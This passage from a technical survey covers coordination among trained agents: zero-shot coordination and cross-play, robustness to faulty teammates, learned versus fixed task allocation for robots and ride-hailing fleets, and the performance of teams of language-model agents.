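Agents that train together can come to rely on conventions. *ConventionPlay* (2026) describes a convention as a feature of two agents' joint behavior that, if they know it, is enough for them to coordinate. In the two-task game from the previous section, one convention is that agent 1 takes A and agent 2 takes B, and the other is the reverse.

Suppose one team happens to learn the first convention and another team the reverse. Each team always succeeds by itself. If agent 1 from the first team works with agent 2 from the second, both take A. In the other mixed pair, both take B.

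Researchers measure this by cross-play, in which agents from separate training runs work together. For two teams x and y, the cross-play score is

XP(x, y) = ½ [J(x₁, y₂) + J(y₁, x₂)]

where J is the average return of a pair, and x₁ is agent 1 from team x. Self-play, by contrast, pairs agents with the partners they trained with. In the example, the self-play score is 1 and the cross-play score is 0. Partners with different conventions can also obstruct each other physically, which *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) measures by counting blocked moves per delivery.

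Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, asked how designers can avoid such failures when they can agree on a training method but can't train their agents together. They called this problem zero-shot coordination because the agents must cooperate the first time they meet. One of their examples was driverless cars from several companies.

In one illustrative game, two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same one, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Ordinary training settles on one of the nine better levers, which is ideal for partners who trained together. But agents from separate runs usually settle on different levers. They match only one time in nine, for an average score of about 0.11. Strangers do better with the 0.9 lever because it's the only one they can single out.

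Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, trains agents to find such choices. It requires a list of symmetries, meaning ways to relabel the environment that leave the problem unchanged, such as swapping two of the better levers. In each training run of the game, it shows the two agents differently relabeled versions. The agents then maximize the average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂))

over all the relabelings φ. An agent that always pulls lever 3 no longer meets a partner that reliably does the same, so a private agreement on lever 3 earns little.

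In tests on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, agents trained by a leading method averaged 23.97 with the partners they trained with but only 2.52 with agents from other training runs. Hanabi players can't see their own cards and depend on hints from others. One agent hinted at a certain color to mean "discard your first card", while a partner from another run took this to mean "play your second card".

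Other-play, which here relabeled the colors, raised the cross-play score to 15.32. Training the agents instead to predict which of their cards were playable raised it to 17.65, and combining the two techniques raised it to 22.07. In a small test, 20 human players averaged 15.75 with an other-play agent and 9.15 with an ordinary one.

A simpler change to training now works better in Hanabi. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) trained agents with IPPO but made its bonus for varied choices five to eight times larger. After training, each agent always took its most probable action.

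| Players | Small bonus: self-play | Small bonus: cross-play | Large bonus: self-play | Large bonus: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With the small bonus, four agents from different runs scored almost nothing together, although each run had produced a nearly perfect team. With the large bonus, mixed teams of two to four players scored nearly as well as teams from a single run. A different network design raised the five-player cross-play score to 23.59.

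Forkel and colleagues also considered policies stored as tables, with one entry for each history and action. They proved that if the bonus is above some threshold, training that follows the exact gradient leads to the same policy wherever it starts. That policy treats interchangeable options alike, so it contains no arbitrary convention.

But a large bonus can also prevent agents from learning a good policy. In one example, Alice knows whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can send an arbitrary signal, show Bob the pet for a penalty, or quit for 1 point. When the penalty is 3 points, agents trained with a large bonus learn to show the pet. When it is 8, showing the pet would still earn 2 points, but Alice learns to quit because Bob's choices during training are too random for her to rely on a correct guess.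 The same problem appeared in Yokai, another cooperative card game, where the gap closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play effectively.

Neither method can divide two interchangeable tasks. If other-play swaps the labels A and B for one agent half the time, the agents choose different tasks exactly half the time, whatever their policies, because choices that differ under one labeling match under the other. A large enough bonus makes each agent choose A and B equally often, so they again choose different tasks only half the time. The agents need an observable difference or a signal they can exchange while working. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses the agents' attention as such a signal. In its example, two separately trained agents must pick the same card, and each reads what the other is attending to until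 they settle on one.

Different companies would also write their own code for any method they agreed on. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues imitated this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) by training other-play agents for Yokai with 22 versions of the code, 11 of which produced competent teams. Agents from different versions averaged 4.85 points together, compared with 4.89 for agents from separate runs of the same version. The difference was well within the margin of error. The test covered one game and one training method, and a single research group wrote all the versions.

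It is still a strong assumption that competing companies will agree on a method. An alternative is to train an agent that can follow several conventions and adapt to its partner. Designers can also write the convention down. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), language models write each player's policy as a Python function, in separate runs that share only a set of written requirements. A critic checks each function separately against these requirements, which have to be unambiguous enough that functions from different runs work together.

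### Larger teams and new members

More agents tend to create more conflict even if the team trains at its new size. Suppose n agents each choose at random among 12 open tasks. The expected number that lose a conflict is

n − 12 × [1 − (11/12)ⁿ]

which is 0.24 for three agents and 0.77 for five. Trained teams show the same trend. In STAT, increasing a MAPPO team from three to five agents, with 12 tasks, raised its forced idleness from 0.165 to 0.269 agents per decision step. The team had 67% more agents but completed tasks only 37% faster.

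Cardei and colleagues trained a new team for each size, so these figures don't cover teams that grow or shrink after training. Many trained policies can't handle such a change. Even if a policy can run with an extra agent, a convention that assigns tasks by agent number gives the newcomer no tasks of its own.

New members may also come from another training run. Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents*, using two-, three- and five-player versions of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. They split the players into a team that had trained together and a group of unfamiliar agents. Agents trained for mixed teams balanced coordination with teammates and with unfamiliar agents better than those that had practiced only with their own partners.

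### Faulty and hostile teammates

Teams trained with CTDE are vulnerable to a teammate malfunctioning. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, point out that agents often can't observe what their teammates are doing, so they learn to expect certain behavior. These expectations are usually correct during training, because every teammate follows its policy. Once a teammate breaks down, the others may keep acting on expectations that are now wrong.

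An obvious defense is to include faults in training, but constant faults can make agents so cautious that they perform badly when everything works. Mguni and colleagues' method, MARTA, therefore learns which faults matter. A program called the Switcher decides at each step whether an agent should malfunction, and which one. A second program, the Adversary, then controls that agent, either at random or so as to do the most damage. The Switcher tries to maximize

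−(team reward + c × number of faults)

with later steps discounted as usual. The cost c makes it choose faults selectively. Suppose a breakdown in a doorway would cost the team 5 points and one on open floor 0.2. With c = 1, only the doorway fault is worth causing, so the agents practice mainly for that. If c is close to 0, the Switcher causes faults almost everywhere.

In a simulated road network, the Switcher concentrated its faults at intersections, entrances and exits, presumably because one stopped vehicle there holds up many others. The largest gains in final performance from adding MARTA were 116.7% in StarCraft battles, 44.6% in a food-gathering game and 21.4% in a chase. Mguni and colleagues proved that the training converges for tables and linear models, but their proof doesn't cover the deep networks used in their experiments.

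Practice with faults helps only if the other agents can detect the fault. If R2 stops on its way to A and R1 can't observe this, R1 gets no signal to take over A, however often it practiced. A silent robot causes the same problem for a coordinator or a consensus auction, but in those systems engineers can set an explicit time limit after which the task becomes available again.

Sensors, motors and surroundings can also differ from those in training. The broadest test of such disturbances is Li, Mao and colleagues' (2025) *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They used three training methods, MAPPO, HAPPO and MADDPG, on 18 tasks in simulations of robotic hands, drone swarms, traffic control and power grids. They trained the teams without disturbances, then tested them under 13 kinds:

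- Six affected what agents observed. They ranged from random noise to errors that a trained attacker chose to mislead the team.
- Six affected what agents did, by mixing a random or harmful policy into the trained one. The harmful part had a weight of 10% if it applied to every agent and 20% if it applied to only one.
- One changed physical properties such as mass or speed. Li and colleagues tried 50 combinations and recorded the worst result.

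The study measured robustness as the reward a team earned during a disturbance, and resilience as the reward it earned afterwards, starting from the state the disturbance left it in. With different training settings and repeated runs, the study included 82,620 experiments.

Disturbances reduced performance by an amount that depended on the task and the kind of disturbance. Teams that did well in undisturbed tests also tended to cope well with mild disturbances. This relationship weakened as the performance losses grew, so a high score in an undisturbed simulation is weak evidence of how a team will handle a serious fault.

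Robustness to one kind of disturbance also did not reliably carry over to another. A team that coped with faulty actions could still fail when its observations were wrong, and one that coped with small errors in every agent could fail when a single agent had a large error. MADDPG was the most robust to disturbed actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO handled disturbed observations better. An operator therefore has to test separately for a bad camera, a weak motor and a slippery floor.

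Some of the most effective defenses were ordinary training settings. Robustness can keep changing after a team's score levels off, so it helped to save the version with the best combined results instead of the last one. Letting the critic learn faster than the policies also helped. Choosing the best settings for each task improved robustness by about 35% on average and resilience by about 60%. Li and colleagues also tested ERNIE, a method designed to make trained teams robust, and found that better settings improved its robustness by about 66%. These percentages are improvements over default settings and don't measure how much of the performance lost to a disturbance the teams recovered.

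A teammate may also work perfectly but pursue its own interest. *Learning to Contest* (2026) studies teams of six in which some members take more than their share. The worst-case exploitation score was 1.8–2.2 when the cooperative agents trained against a fixed opponent, and fell to 1.2–1.5 when they trained against an exploiter that also kept learning. A further test tried larger groups of exploiters, but a single exploiter was the worst case, because a group left less cooperative work to profit from.

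### Why copies of one policy fail together

A trained team has no coordinator that can break down, but its agents often run copies of the same network, so they make the same mistakes when they observe the same thing. If glare on a wet floor makes the network mistake an open door for a wall, every robot that approaches the door under those conditions will turn back. A spare robot with the same network can replace one with a flat battery, but it will also turn back at the door.

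Suppose five robots each have a policy that fails in 1% of situations. If their failures were independent, all five would fail together in one in ten billion situations (0.01⁵). If they run copies of the same policy and observe the same thing, all five fail together in 1% of situations. Separately trained networks would fall somewhere in between, since they usually learn in the same simulator with the same reward and so fail in some of the same situations.

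Giving every robot the same network also helps attackers, because an input that misleads one robot will probably mislead the others. Li and colleagues found that sharing one network often reduced robustness and resilience. They suggest that agents with a shared policy learn to rely on their teammates following it too, which makes them vulnerable when a disturbance changes how teammates behave. Sharing did the most harm where agents needed different strategies, as in the traffic and power-grid tasks. But they recommend sharing for identical agents, where a further analysis favored it.

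Giving each robot a different network isn't a simple cure, because the networks would have to learn compatible conventions. Software updates raise the same problem. Engineers normally install a new version on a few machines first, so that a fault can't stop all of them. But if the new network comes from a fresh training run, the updated robots may follow a different convention from the rest, and the fleet could have more conflicts during the changeover than with either version alone. Cross-play tests between the old and new versions could reveal this before any robot gets the update.

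## Robot teams: fixed rules and learned policies compared and combined

A fair comparison of fixed rules and learned policies requires the same robots, tasks and disturbances for both. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) set up such a comparison in *Reinforcement Learning Based Heterogeneous Task Allocation Under Spatio-Temporal Environmental Uncertainty*, using a simulation of autonomous boats working at sea during passing storms.

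The boats have three kinds of task. Gathering information takes one boat with the right capability, and transport takes one boat of a particular type. Maintenance takes several boats and can't start until all of them have arrived. New tasks keep appearing during the mission. Storms slow the boats and make their messages more likely to get lost, and none of the methods has access to the storms' locations.

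Each boat runs its own copy of the learned policy. Lin and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning with a single reward at the end of each mission, which was lower for longer missions. They compared it with two central planners, one greedy and one using the Hungarian algorithm, and with two fixed methods that have no coordinator. In one of these, each boat takes the task with the shortest expected time, and the other is the consensus auction CBBA. All four fixed methods assign tasks using the expected travel time plus the expected working time.

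The table gives the mean makespan in time steps over 100 missions per setting, with half of the tasks being information gathering.

| Method | Who decides | 12 boats, 50 tasks | 100 boats, 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | Each boat | 75.9 | 87.3 |
| Greedy | Central planner | 101.8 | 91.4 |
| Greedy | Each boat | 85.8 | 93.6 |
| CBBA | The boats, by exchanging bids | 90.5 | 105.3 |
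| Hungarian algorithm | Central planner | 109.0 | 99.5 |

The learned policy had the lowest mean makespan in all 18 settings (six problem sizes, each with three mixes of tasks). But its lead over the central greedy planner shrank from 25.9 steps with 12 boats to 4.2 with 100. Makespans with 100 boats had a standard deviation of about 25 steps, so if the missions were independent, the 4.2-step difference has a standard error of about 3.5 and could be due to chance. The leads in the other two mixes at this size were 5.7 and 8.5 steps, so the advantage is probably real but small.

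Much of the learned policy's lead over the central planner in the small team comes from letting the boats choose their own tasks. Under a central planner, a boat stays idle if its report or the planner's order gets lost, which hurts a team of 12 more than a team of 100. Letting each boat apply the greedy rule itself cut the makespan from 101.8 to 85.8, and the learned policy cut it by another 9.9, so about 60% of the total improvement came from using a fixed rule without a coordinator. With 100 boats, the central greedy planner did slightly better than boats choosing greedily for themselves.

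The fixed methods also used cost estimates that assumed calm weather. The learned policy received the same estimates, but in training it could learn how far to rely on them. Lin and colleagues didn't test the fixed methods with estimates corrected for storms, which might have narrowed the gap. The Hungarian algorithm was at a further disadvantage because it minimizes the total cost of the current round, not the makespan. It did worse than the central greedy planner in every setting, even with the same cost estimates.

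Finally, the test storms came from the same simulator as the training storms, so the results provide no evidence about other kinds of weather or a real sea. Lin and colleagues trained the policy with 12 to 30 boats and 75 to 150 tasks, and the results do show that it works in much larger teams.

A learned policy also won in *Learning Policies for Dynamic Coalition Formation in Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (Bezerra, dos Santos and Park, 2024), where tasks need one, two or three robots at once and each robot can observe only nearby cells. Robots trained with an extended version of MAPPO scored higher than PCFA, a market-based method, in all ten settings. However, the researchers had to adapt PCFA to robots with limited sight, and they trained a new policy for each setting. Part of the lead came from the robots' freedom to change tasks on the way. A version that kept each choice until the robot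 arrived did worse, especially when new tasks appeared often. The robots learned how often to reconsider, whereas designers of the coordinators described earlier set a margin by hand.

### Where fixed methods match or beat learning

*Bigraph Matching Weighted with Learnt Incentive Function for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (Paul, Maurer and Chowdhury, 2024) compares three methods of assigning tasks to robots that carry goods from a depot to sites with deadlines. In the first, an expert's formula rates each pairing of robot and task, and the Hungarian algorithm picks the assignment. The second replaces the formula with a neural network but keeps the Hungarian algorithm. In the third, a neural network chooses each robot's task directly.

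The expert's formula is

w = l × e^(−t/550)

where l is the range the robot would have left after doing the task and returning to the depot, and t is the number of seconds until it finishes the task. The weight is zero if the robot would miss the deadline or run out of power. A robot that would finish in 100 seconds with 3 kilometers of range left gets a weight of 2.50. One that would finish in 300 seconds with 4 kilometers left gets 2.32, so the formula favors the first.

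With 50 tasks and 6 robots, the size used in training, the expert's formula had the highest median share of completed tasks, but its lead over the learned weights was not statistically significant. The learned weights beat the direct policy by about 3%. In larger problems with 500 tasks, the learned weights did better than the formula with 60 robots but slightly worse with 120. Paul and colleagues suggest that this is partly because their network could consider only 50 tasks and 6 robots at a time. The learned weights' results varied less from run to run, which may matter more to an operator than a small difference in the median.

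Exact matching also beat some learned methods in tests by the ride-hailing company DiDi. In *GenMatch*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replayed past orders from three cities in a simulator. DiDi's production system, which scores each pairing of driver and order and then matches them with the Hungarian algorithm, beat two multi-agent learning methods, CoRide and CoopRide, on every measure. The share of orders that ended in a completed ride was 0.7 to 2.5% lower with the learned methods. However, the production system also uses trained models to predict whether a driver will accept an order and whether either side will cancel.

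In small problems, researchers can measure how far a learned policy falls short of the optimum by trying every possible plan. *Collaborative Task and Path Planning for Heterogeneous Robotic Teams using Multi-Agent PPO* (2026) did this for three policies, each for a different number of targets. As the number of targets rose, performance fell from 92% to 91% to 84% of the optimum for the team's total effort, and from 86% to 81% to 73% for the time to finish. The comparison is somewhat harsh on the policies, because they had to balance both aims while the search optimized one at a time.

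### Learned costs with exact matching

According to *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (2025), learned methods often struggle to guarantee an assignment without conflicts. One way to avoid this is to have a network estimate the costs or values and an exact algorithm choose the assignment, as in Paul and colleagues' second method.

Ride-hailing companies use this combination on a large scale. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe how it works at Lyft:

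1. Every few seconds, the program collects all waiting riders and available drivers.
2. It gives each feasible pair of rider i and driver j a weight wᵢⱼ, using learned estimates of drivers' future earnings.
3. A matching algorithm, such as the Hungarian algorithm, picks the set of pairs with the highest total weight, with at most one driver per rider and one rider per driver.
4. The program updates its estimates from what drivers actually earn, and uses them in later rounds.

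Collecting requests before matching them already avoids some of the losses from assigning each one as it arrives. In Azagirre and colleagues' example with two riders and two drivers, this cuts total pickup time from 12 minutes to 8.

The learned part accounts for where each trip leaves the driver. Let V(s) be the amount a driver can expect to earn from place and time s onward. In simplified form, the weight of a match is

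w = fare + γV(destination) − V(current position)

where γ discounts later earnings. Suppose γ is 1 and V is $15 at the driver's current position. A $20 trip to an airport that is short of drivers, where V is $30, has a weight of 35. A $24 trip to a quiet suburb, where V is $12, has a weight of only 21. The matching therefore tends to favor the airport trip, although its fare is lower.

Lyft introduced the method in all its markets in 2021. Azagirre and colleagues estimated that it added more than $30 million a year in revenue, based on weeks of experiments that alternated between the old and new algorithms. DiDi's earlier system, described in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022), also passes learned values to a matching algorithm. Its designers can adjust how much the immediate reward counts relative to the driver's later prospects.

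The guarantee against duplicates still holds when the costs are wrong. Even if a faulty network produced random numbers, the algorithm would send at most one driver to each rider. But the constraints also allow it to send no driver, so if the network gives every trip from a certain suburb a negative weight, the algorithm can leave those riders waiting indefinitely.

*Hybrid Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Mobility on Demand Systems* (Enders, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to fleets of driverless taxis. A network processes each pair of vehicle and request separately and outputs a probability of accepting it. If accepting is more likely than rejecting, the probability becomes the pair's score; otherwise the score is zero. The Hungarian algorithm then picks the assignment with the highest total score.

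Suppose vehicle 1 scores 0.9 for request X and 0.8 for request Y, while vehicle 2 scores 0.7 for X and zero for Y. Both vehicles would accept X. The algorithm gives X to vehicle 2 and Y to vehicle 1, because that totals 1.5, while giving X to vehicle 1 totals only 0.9. The network doesn't have to learn to avoid duplicates, because the matching step resolves them during training as well.

In tests on real taxi data, this method beat a greedy policy in every case, earning up to 5% more profit. In most cases it also beat model predictive control, which plans ahead using a forecast. That planner's results were much less stable, and in individual cases it did up to 60% worse than the greedy policy. A follow-up paper, *Multi-Agent Soft Actor-Critic with Global Loss for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Fleet Control* (Woywood, Wiltfang and colleagues, 2024), changed the training to take better account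 of the whole fleet's actions and outperformed existing methods by up to 12.9% in dispatching.

### Learned bids in an auction

An auction can separate learning from assignment in the same way, with a model producing the bids and a fixed rule choosing the winner. *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) applies this to three models that share one robot. One can only turn it, one moves it and one stops it. At each step, every model receives recent camera images and submits a sealed bid. A bid of 0 means its action can't help now, and 0.8 means the robot can't make progress without it. The highest bidder acts and passes a share of its income, equal to its bid, back to the model that acted before it.

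The rule guarantees that exactly one model controls the robot at each step, however bad the bids are, but that model may be the wrong one. If the turning model bids 0.8 in a straight corridor, it can turn the robot toward a wall.

An auction depends on the ranking of the bids, and a moderate error can change that ranking. Li, Bakshi and colleagues (2026), in *Auction-Based Task Allocation with Energy-Conscientious Trajectory Optimization for AMR Fleets*, measured this in simulated factories. To save energy, the robots bid their expected energy use, estimated with fixed formulas. The estimates were off by 15.7%, which reduced the accuracy of the ranking to 87%. On uniform floors, robots that bid their distance instead did 3.5% better. Bidding energy did 2 to 2.4% better only where friction varied enough between areas and the formula accounted for it. A learned bid would also have to be accurate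 enough to improve on a simple one.

Learned bids can make a consensus auction less efficient and can also keep it from ending. In CBAA, the robots still agree on a single winner if each keeps its bid fixed while the lists spread. CBBA's guarantees, however, depend on diminishing marginal gain, which ordinary training does not ensure in a neural network. If a network bids more for one parcel after winning another nearby, the auction may never end. Designers would have to build the condition into the network or correct the bids afterwards.

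The robots also need to apply the rule to the same bids. In *Communication-Free Distributed Multi-Robot Task Allocation under Partial Observations Using Labeled Multi-Bernoulli Filtering* (2026), each robot estimates where the others are, calculates everyone's bids and runs the same greedy auction by itself. As with DMCHBA, robots with different information can therefore choose the same task, and replacing the distance formula with a neural network wouldn't prevent this.

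### Learned choices with a fixed tie-break

Agents can also choose for themselves and use a fixed rule only when their choices conflict. *Improving Multi-agent Coordination by Learning to Estimate Contention* (Danassis, Wiedemair and Faltings, 2021) presents such a method, ALMA-Learning, for agents that repeatedly compete for the same resources and don't exchange messages.

Suppose three robots need charging points, and each knows only how useful each point is to itself.

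| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| R2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| R3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

R2 claims Y, while R1 and R3 both try to claim X. Each then gives way with a probability of

1 − loss

where the loss is how much it expects to lose by switching. Before any learning, each robot compares X with its own second choice. R1 expects to lose 0.5, so it gives way half the time. R3 expects to lose only 0.1, so it gives way 90% of the time. But when R3 looks for its second choice, R2 already has Y, and R3 ends up at Z, which is useless to it. The total is 2, whereas sending R1 to Z would have produced 2.5.

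ALMA-Learning corrects this with experience. After each round in which a robot ends up with something worse than its first choice, it updates its estimate for that choice:

new loss = (1 − α) × old loss + α × actual loss

With α = 0.5, one bad round raises R3's estimate from 0.1 to 0.55, and further bad rounds bring it close to 1. R3 then almost never gives way, so R1 goes to Z. Each robot also learns which resource to try first, so it no longer starts with one it usually loses.

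In three kinds of simulated problem, the total value was 0 to 2.26% below the optimum that the Hungarian algorithm found. With the same tie-break but no learning, it was up to 16.88% below the optimum. The robots did not need a coordinator or messages from each other, but each had to detect collisions and which resources were free, for example through a one-bit signal from the charging point.

The fixed rule ensures that no two agents keep the same resource, even if their estimates are wrong. It doesn't guarantee the best assignment, and it resolves collisions only after they happen. This works well if a robot can claim a charging point remotely, but if it has to drive there to discover a collision, the trip is wasted. The tie-break in STAT avoids the wasted trip by settling each conflict before the agents travel.

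### Learned central dispatchers

A neural network can also replace the assignment algorithm and assign tasks centrally, as DiDi's GenMatch does for ride-hailing. The network receives all waiting orders and available drivers and selects one pair. A fixed mask then removes all other pairs that include that driver or order, and the network selects again until no pairs remain.

The mask still guarantees that there are no duplicates, but because the network picks pairs one at a time, the assignment may not be the best even by the network's own scores. Liu and colleagues still found that it worked better in practice. In live tests in three cities, GenMatch raised the share of completed rides by 3.86% over the production system and cut pickup times by 1.84%. A hybrid that fed the new network's predictions into the old matching system raised completed rides by half as much, 1.93%, but cut pickup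 times by 4.85%. Better predictions therefore explain much of the improvement, and the learned dispatcher wasn't better on every measure.

DiDi added other fixed safeguards around the network. A separate process checks and locks the network's choices before they become final, which prevents conflicts with the company's other services. If the network takes too long, fails or produces an unusable answer, the older dispatch engine takes over automatically. Because that engine works differently, it is less likely to fail on the same input than a second copy of GenMatch would be.

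A learned coordinator without such a mask offers much less protection. In *Brittle by Design?*, Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu (2026) trained coordinators for ten simulated firefighting aircraft. Every ten minutes, the coordinator assigns each aircraft one of 17 tactics, such as protecting urban areas. Each aircraft then picks its own target without consulting the others, so two can choose the same patch of fire. The coordinator may learn to assign tactics that make this less common, but no rule prevents it.

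Çetinkaya and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how well such a coordinator works in places where it hasn't trained. They trained one coordinator on fires in Palisades, California, one on fires in a harder Pyrenees scenario, and one on both at once. Each trained on 150,000 missions. They then tested all three on 1,000 fires in each place, including Salamis, a Greek island where none of them had trained. A score near 1 means little damage, and a negative score means the fire escaped the region.

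| Coordinator | Palisades | Pyrenees | Salamis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Palisades | 0.972 | −0.113 | 0.381 |
| Trained on the Pyrenees | 0.943 | 0.017 | 0.785 |
| Trained on both | 0.973 | 0.018 | 0.824 |
| Fixed role for each type of aircraft | 0.853 | −0.088 | 0.588 |
| Random tactics | 0.860 | −0.122 | 0.420 |

The coordinator trained only on Palisades contained 98.1% of fires there, compared with 87.4% for the fixed roles. In the Pyrenees it contained 6.2%, fewer than the fixed roles, and in Salamis it scored lower than even random tactics. Fires in Palisades are easy enough that random tactics usually work, so training there probably did little to teach the coordinator tactics for harder fires. The coordinator trained in the Pyrenees did far better in new places, but it contained only 15.5% of fires in the Pyrenees, where the fleet was too small for most of them.

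Training on both places gave the best average in all three. A coordinator that trained first on Palisades and then on the Pyrenees, with half of the missions in each, did worse in both than one that trained on them concurrently. Variety within one place also mattered. When every training fire in the Pyrenees started at the same point, the coordinator scored 0.927 on fires from that point and −0.069 on fires from varied starting points.

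The fixed roles were a weak baseline because they never changed during a mission, and Çetinkaya and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what written rules can do. The simulation also gave the coordinator perfect information, and every aircraft followed its orders. Neither condition held in the storms that Lin and colleagues studied, and central planners lost much of their effectiveness as a result.

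## Teams of language-model agents

Agents built on large language models read and write text, so they coordinate through text. In a software project, they edit a shared collection of files called a repository. A task list records what needs doing, who has claimed each task and what is finished, and agents may also send each other messages in ordinary language. Often each agent edits a private copy of the repository and merges it into the shared one with git, a program that tracks versions. Git automatically combines changes to different parts of a file. If two agents have changed the same lines, git reports a merge conflict, and someone has to reconcile the versions.

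Agents can read the same task list and still conflict. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of three Gemini agents that had to write a set of small functions. In the first round, all three claimed task 1, a function for formatting numbers. They had replied at the same time, and the list they had all received showed the task as free. They also understood the task differently, with one planning to round to two decimal places and another to three.

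### Tasks assigned beforehand or claimed by the agents

Mieczkowski and colleagues ran an experiment on who should divide the work in a team of agents. Teams had one to five agents, and every agent in a team ran the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2). Each team had to write 20 Python functions that together made up a mathematics library, a data-analysis program or a program for drawing graphics. Each function had its own file and tests already prepared.

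Each project came in three versions. In the parallel version, 18 functions didn't depend on any others. In the mixed version, ten functions formed a chain, each depending on the one before it, and the other ten were independent. In the serial version, the chain had 16 functions. Each combination had five runs.

In half of the experiment, a program assigned all the tasks before work began. It gave each chain to a single agent and dealt out the remaining tasks in turn. In the other half, the agents claimed tasks themselves and could discuss who should do what. Both types of team received an updated task list every round and had a lock that stopped an agent from editing a file while another agent held it.

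Even perfect coordination can speed up a project only so much. According to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if a share p of the work can run in parallel, then n agents can be at most

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

times as fast as one. Mieczkowski and colleagues set p at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 for the three versions, so the limits for five agents are about 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2. Teams with assigned tasks followed this pattern, gaining most on the parallel version and almost nothing on the serial one. On the parallel version, GPT-5.2 and Gemini teams fell clearly short of the limit, while Claude teams did not.

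The table gives medians across all models and projects. Speedup is one agent's time divided by the team's time.

| | Assigned beforehand | Claimed by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Wait for the slowest member, seconds per round | 2.64 | 1.42 |

A speedup of 0.88 means the typical self-claiming team took about 14% longer than a single agent. Its members edited the same files at once, rewrote files that teammates had finished, and tried to write functions that depended on others not yet written. They also sent more messages and spent more rounds without completing anything. The lock couldn't prevent all this because, as in Sarkar's simulation, it gave protection only while an agent held it.

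The medians probably make the self-claiming teams look better than they were. When a run hit the round limit, Mieczkowski and colleagues repeated it up to two times, and they excluded runs that still didn't finish. Only self-claiming teams needed these repeats: 60 with GPT-5.2, 26 with Claude and five with Gemini. Agents also marked their own tasks as complete, and no program checked that the tests had passed.

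When one member was slow, teams whose agents claimed their own tasks did better than teams with fixed assignments, because faster agents could take the unclaimed tasks. With fixed assignments, an agent that finished early had nothing to do. In one Gemini run on a mixed project, where the remaining tasks all belonged to one agent, 45% of replies accomplished nothing, and an idle teammate kept offering help.

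Those idle messages use tokens, which cost money. On serial projects, teams with assigned tasks used 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent but were only 1.13 times as fast. For teams whose agents claimed their own tasks, token use grew more than speed in all three versions.

Two limits of the experiment matter for the choice between an allocation layer and learned coordination. First, the assignment was fixed before the run, and the longer waits resulted from never reassigning tasks. A live coordinator could have avoided them by moving tasks away from a slow agent, but it would also have taken time and tokens, and it could have failed. Second, the program had a complete list of which functions depended on which, an advantage it would rarely have in a real project.

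The other limit is that the self-claiming agents were general-purpose models instructed to pick tasks and had not been trained to coordinate, so their results can't show how well a trained team would do. They were copies of one model that received the same list, much like the identical agents in the two-task game, but they had names (Dev1, Dev2 and so on). A simple convention, such as each agent starting with the task that matches its number, would have prevented the triple claim in the first round.

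### When a team does better than one agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared more kinds of team on more kinds of task. The revised version of 2026 covers 260 configurations, which combine six benchmarks, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and five designs:

- One agent works alone.
- Independent agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs without checking them.
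- A central coordinator divides the problem, collects the results and checks them.
- In the decentralized design, agents discuss the problem in rounds until they agree.
- A hybrid has a coordinator but also lets agents talk to each other.

All designs had the same tools and the same total budget for reasoning, so a team couldn't do better just by computing more. The table gives the single agent's success rate and each team's relative difference from that rate.

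| Task | One agent | Independent | Central coordinator | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Sequential planning | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

The hybrid also did 39.1% worse than a single agent on sequential planning. On the sixth benchmark, which consists of command-line tasks, independent agents did 1.7% better than a single agent, and centrally coordinated teams did 19.2% worse. Across all the results, teams did 0.3% worse on average.

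Financial analysis suits a team because its parts can be done separately. One agent can read the news, another a company's filings and a third its operations, and the coordinator combines what they find. In the planning benchmark, agents craft items in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. A single agent could make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A coordinator split this job among three agents, assigning one to research the recipe, one to check the inventory and one to craft. The lookup took no time and the inventory was already visible to everyone, so the first two agents used up part of the shared budget without contributing anything.

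The most robust finding from Kim and colleagues was that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. If this holds for newer models, which solve far more tasks alone, fewer and fewer benchmark tasks justify using a team.

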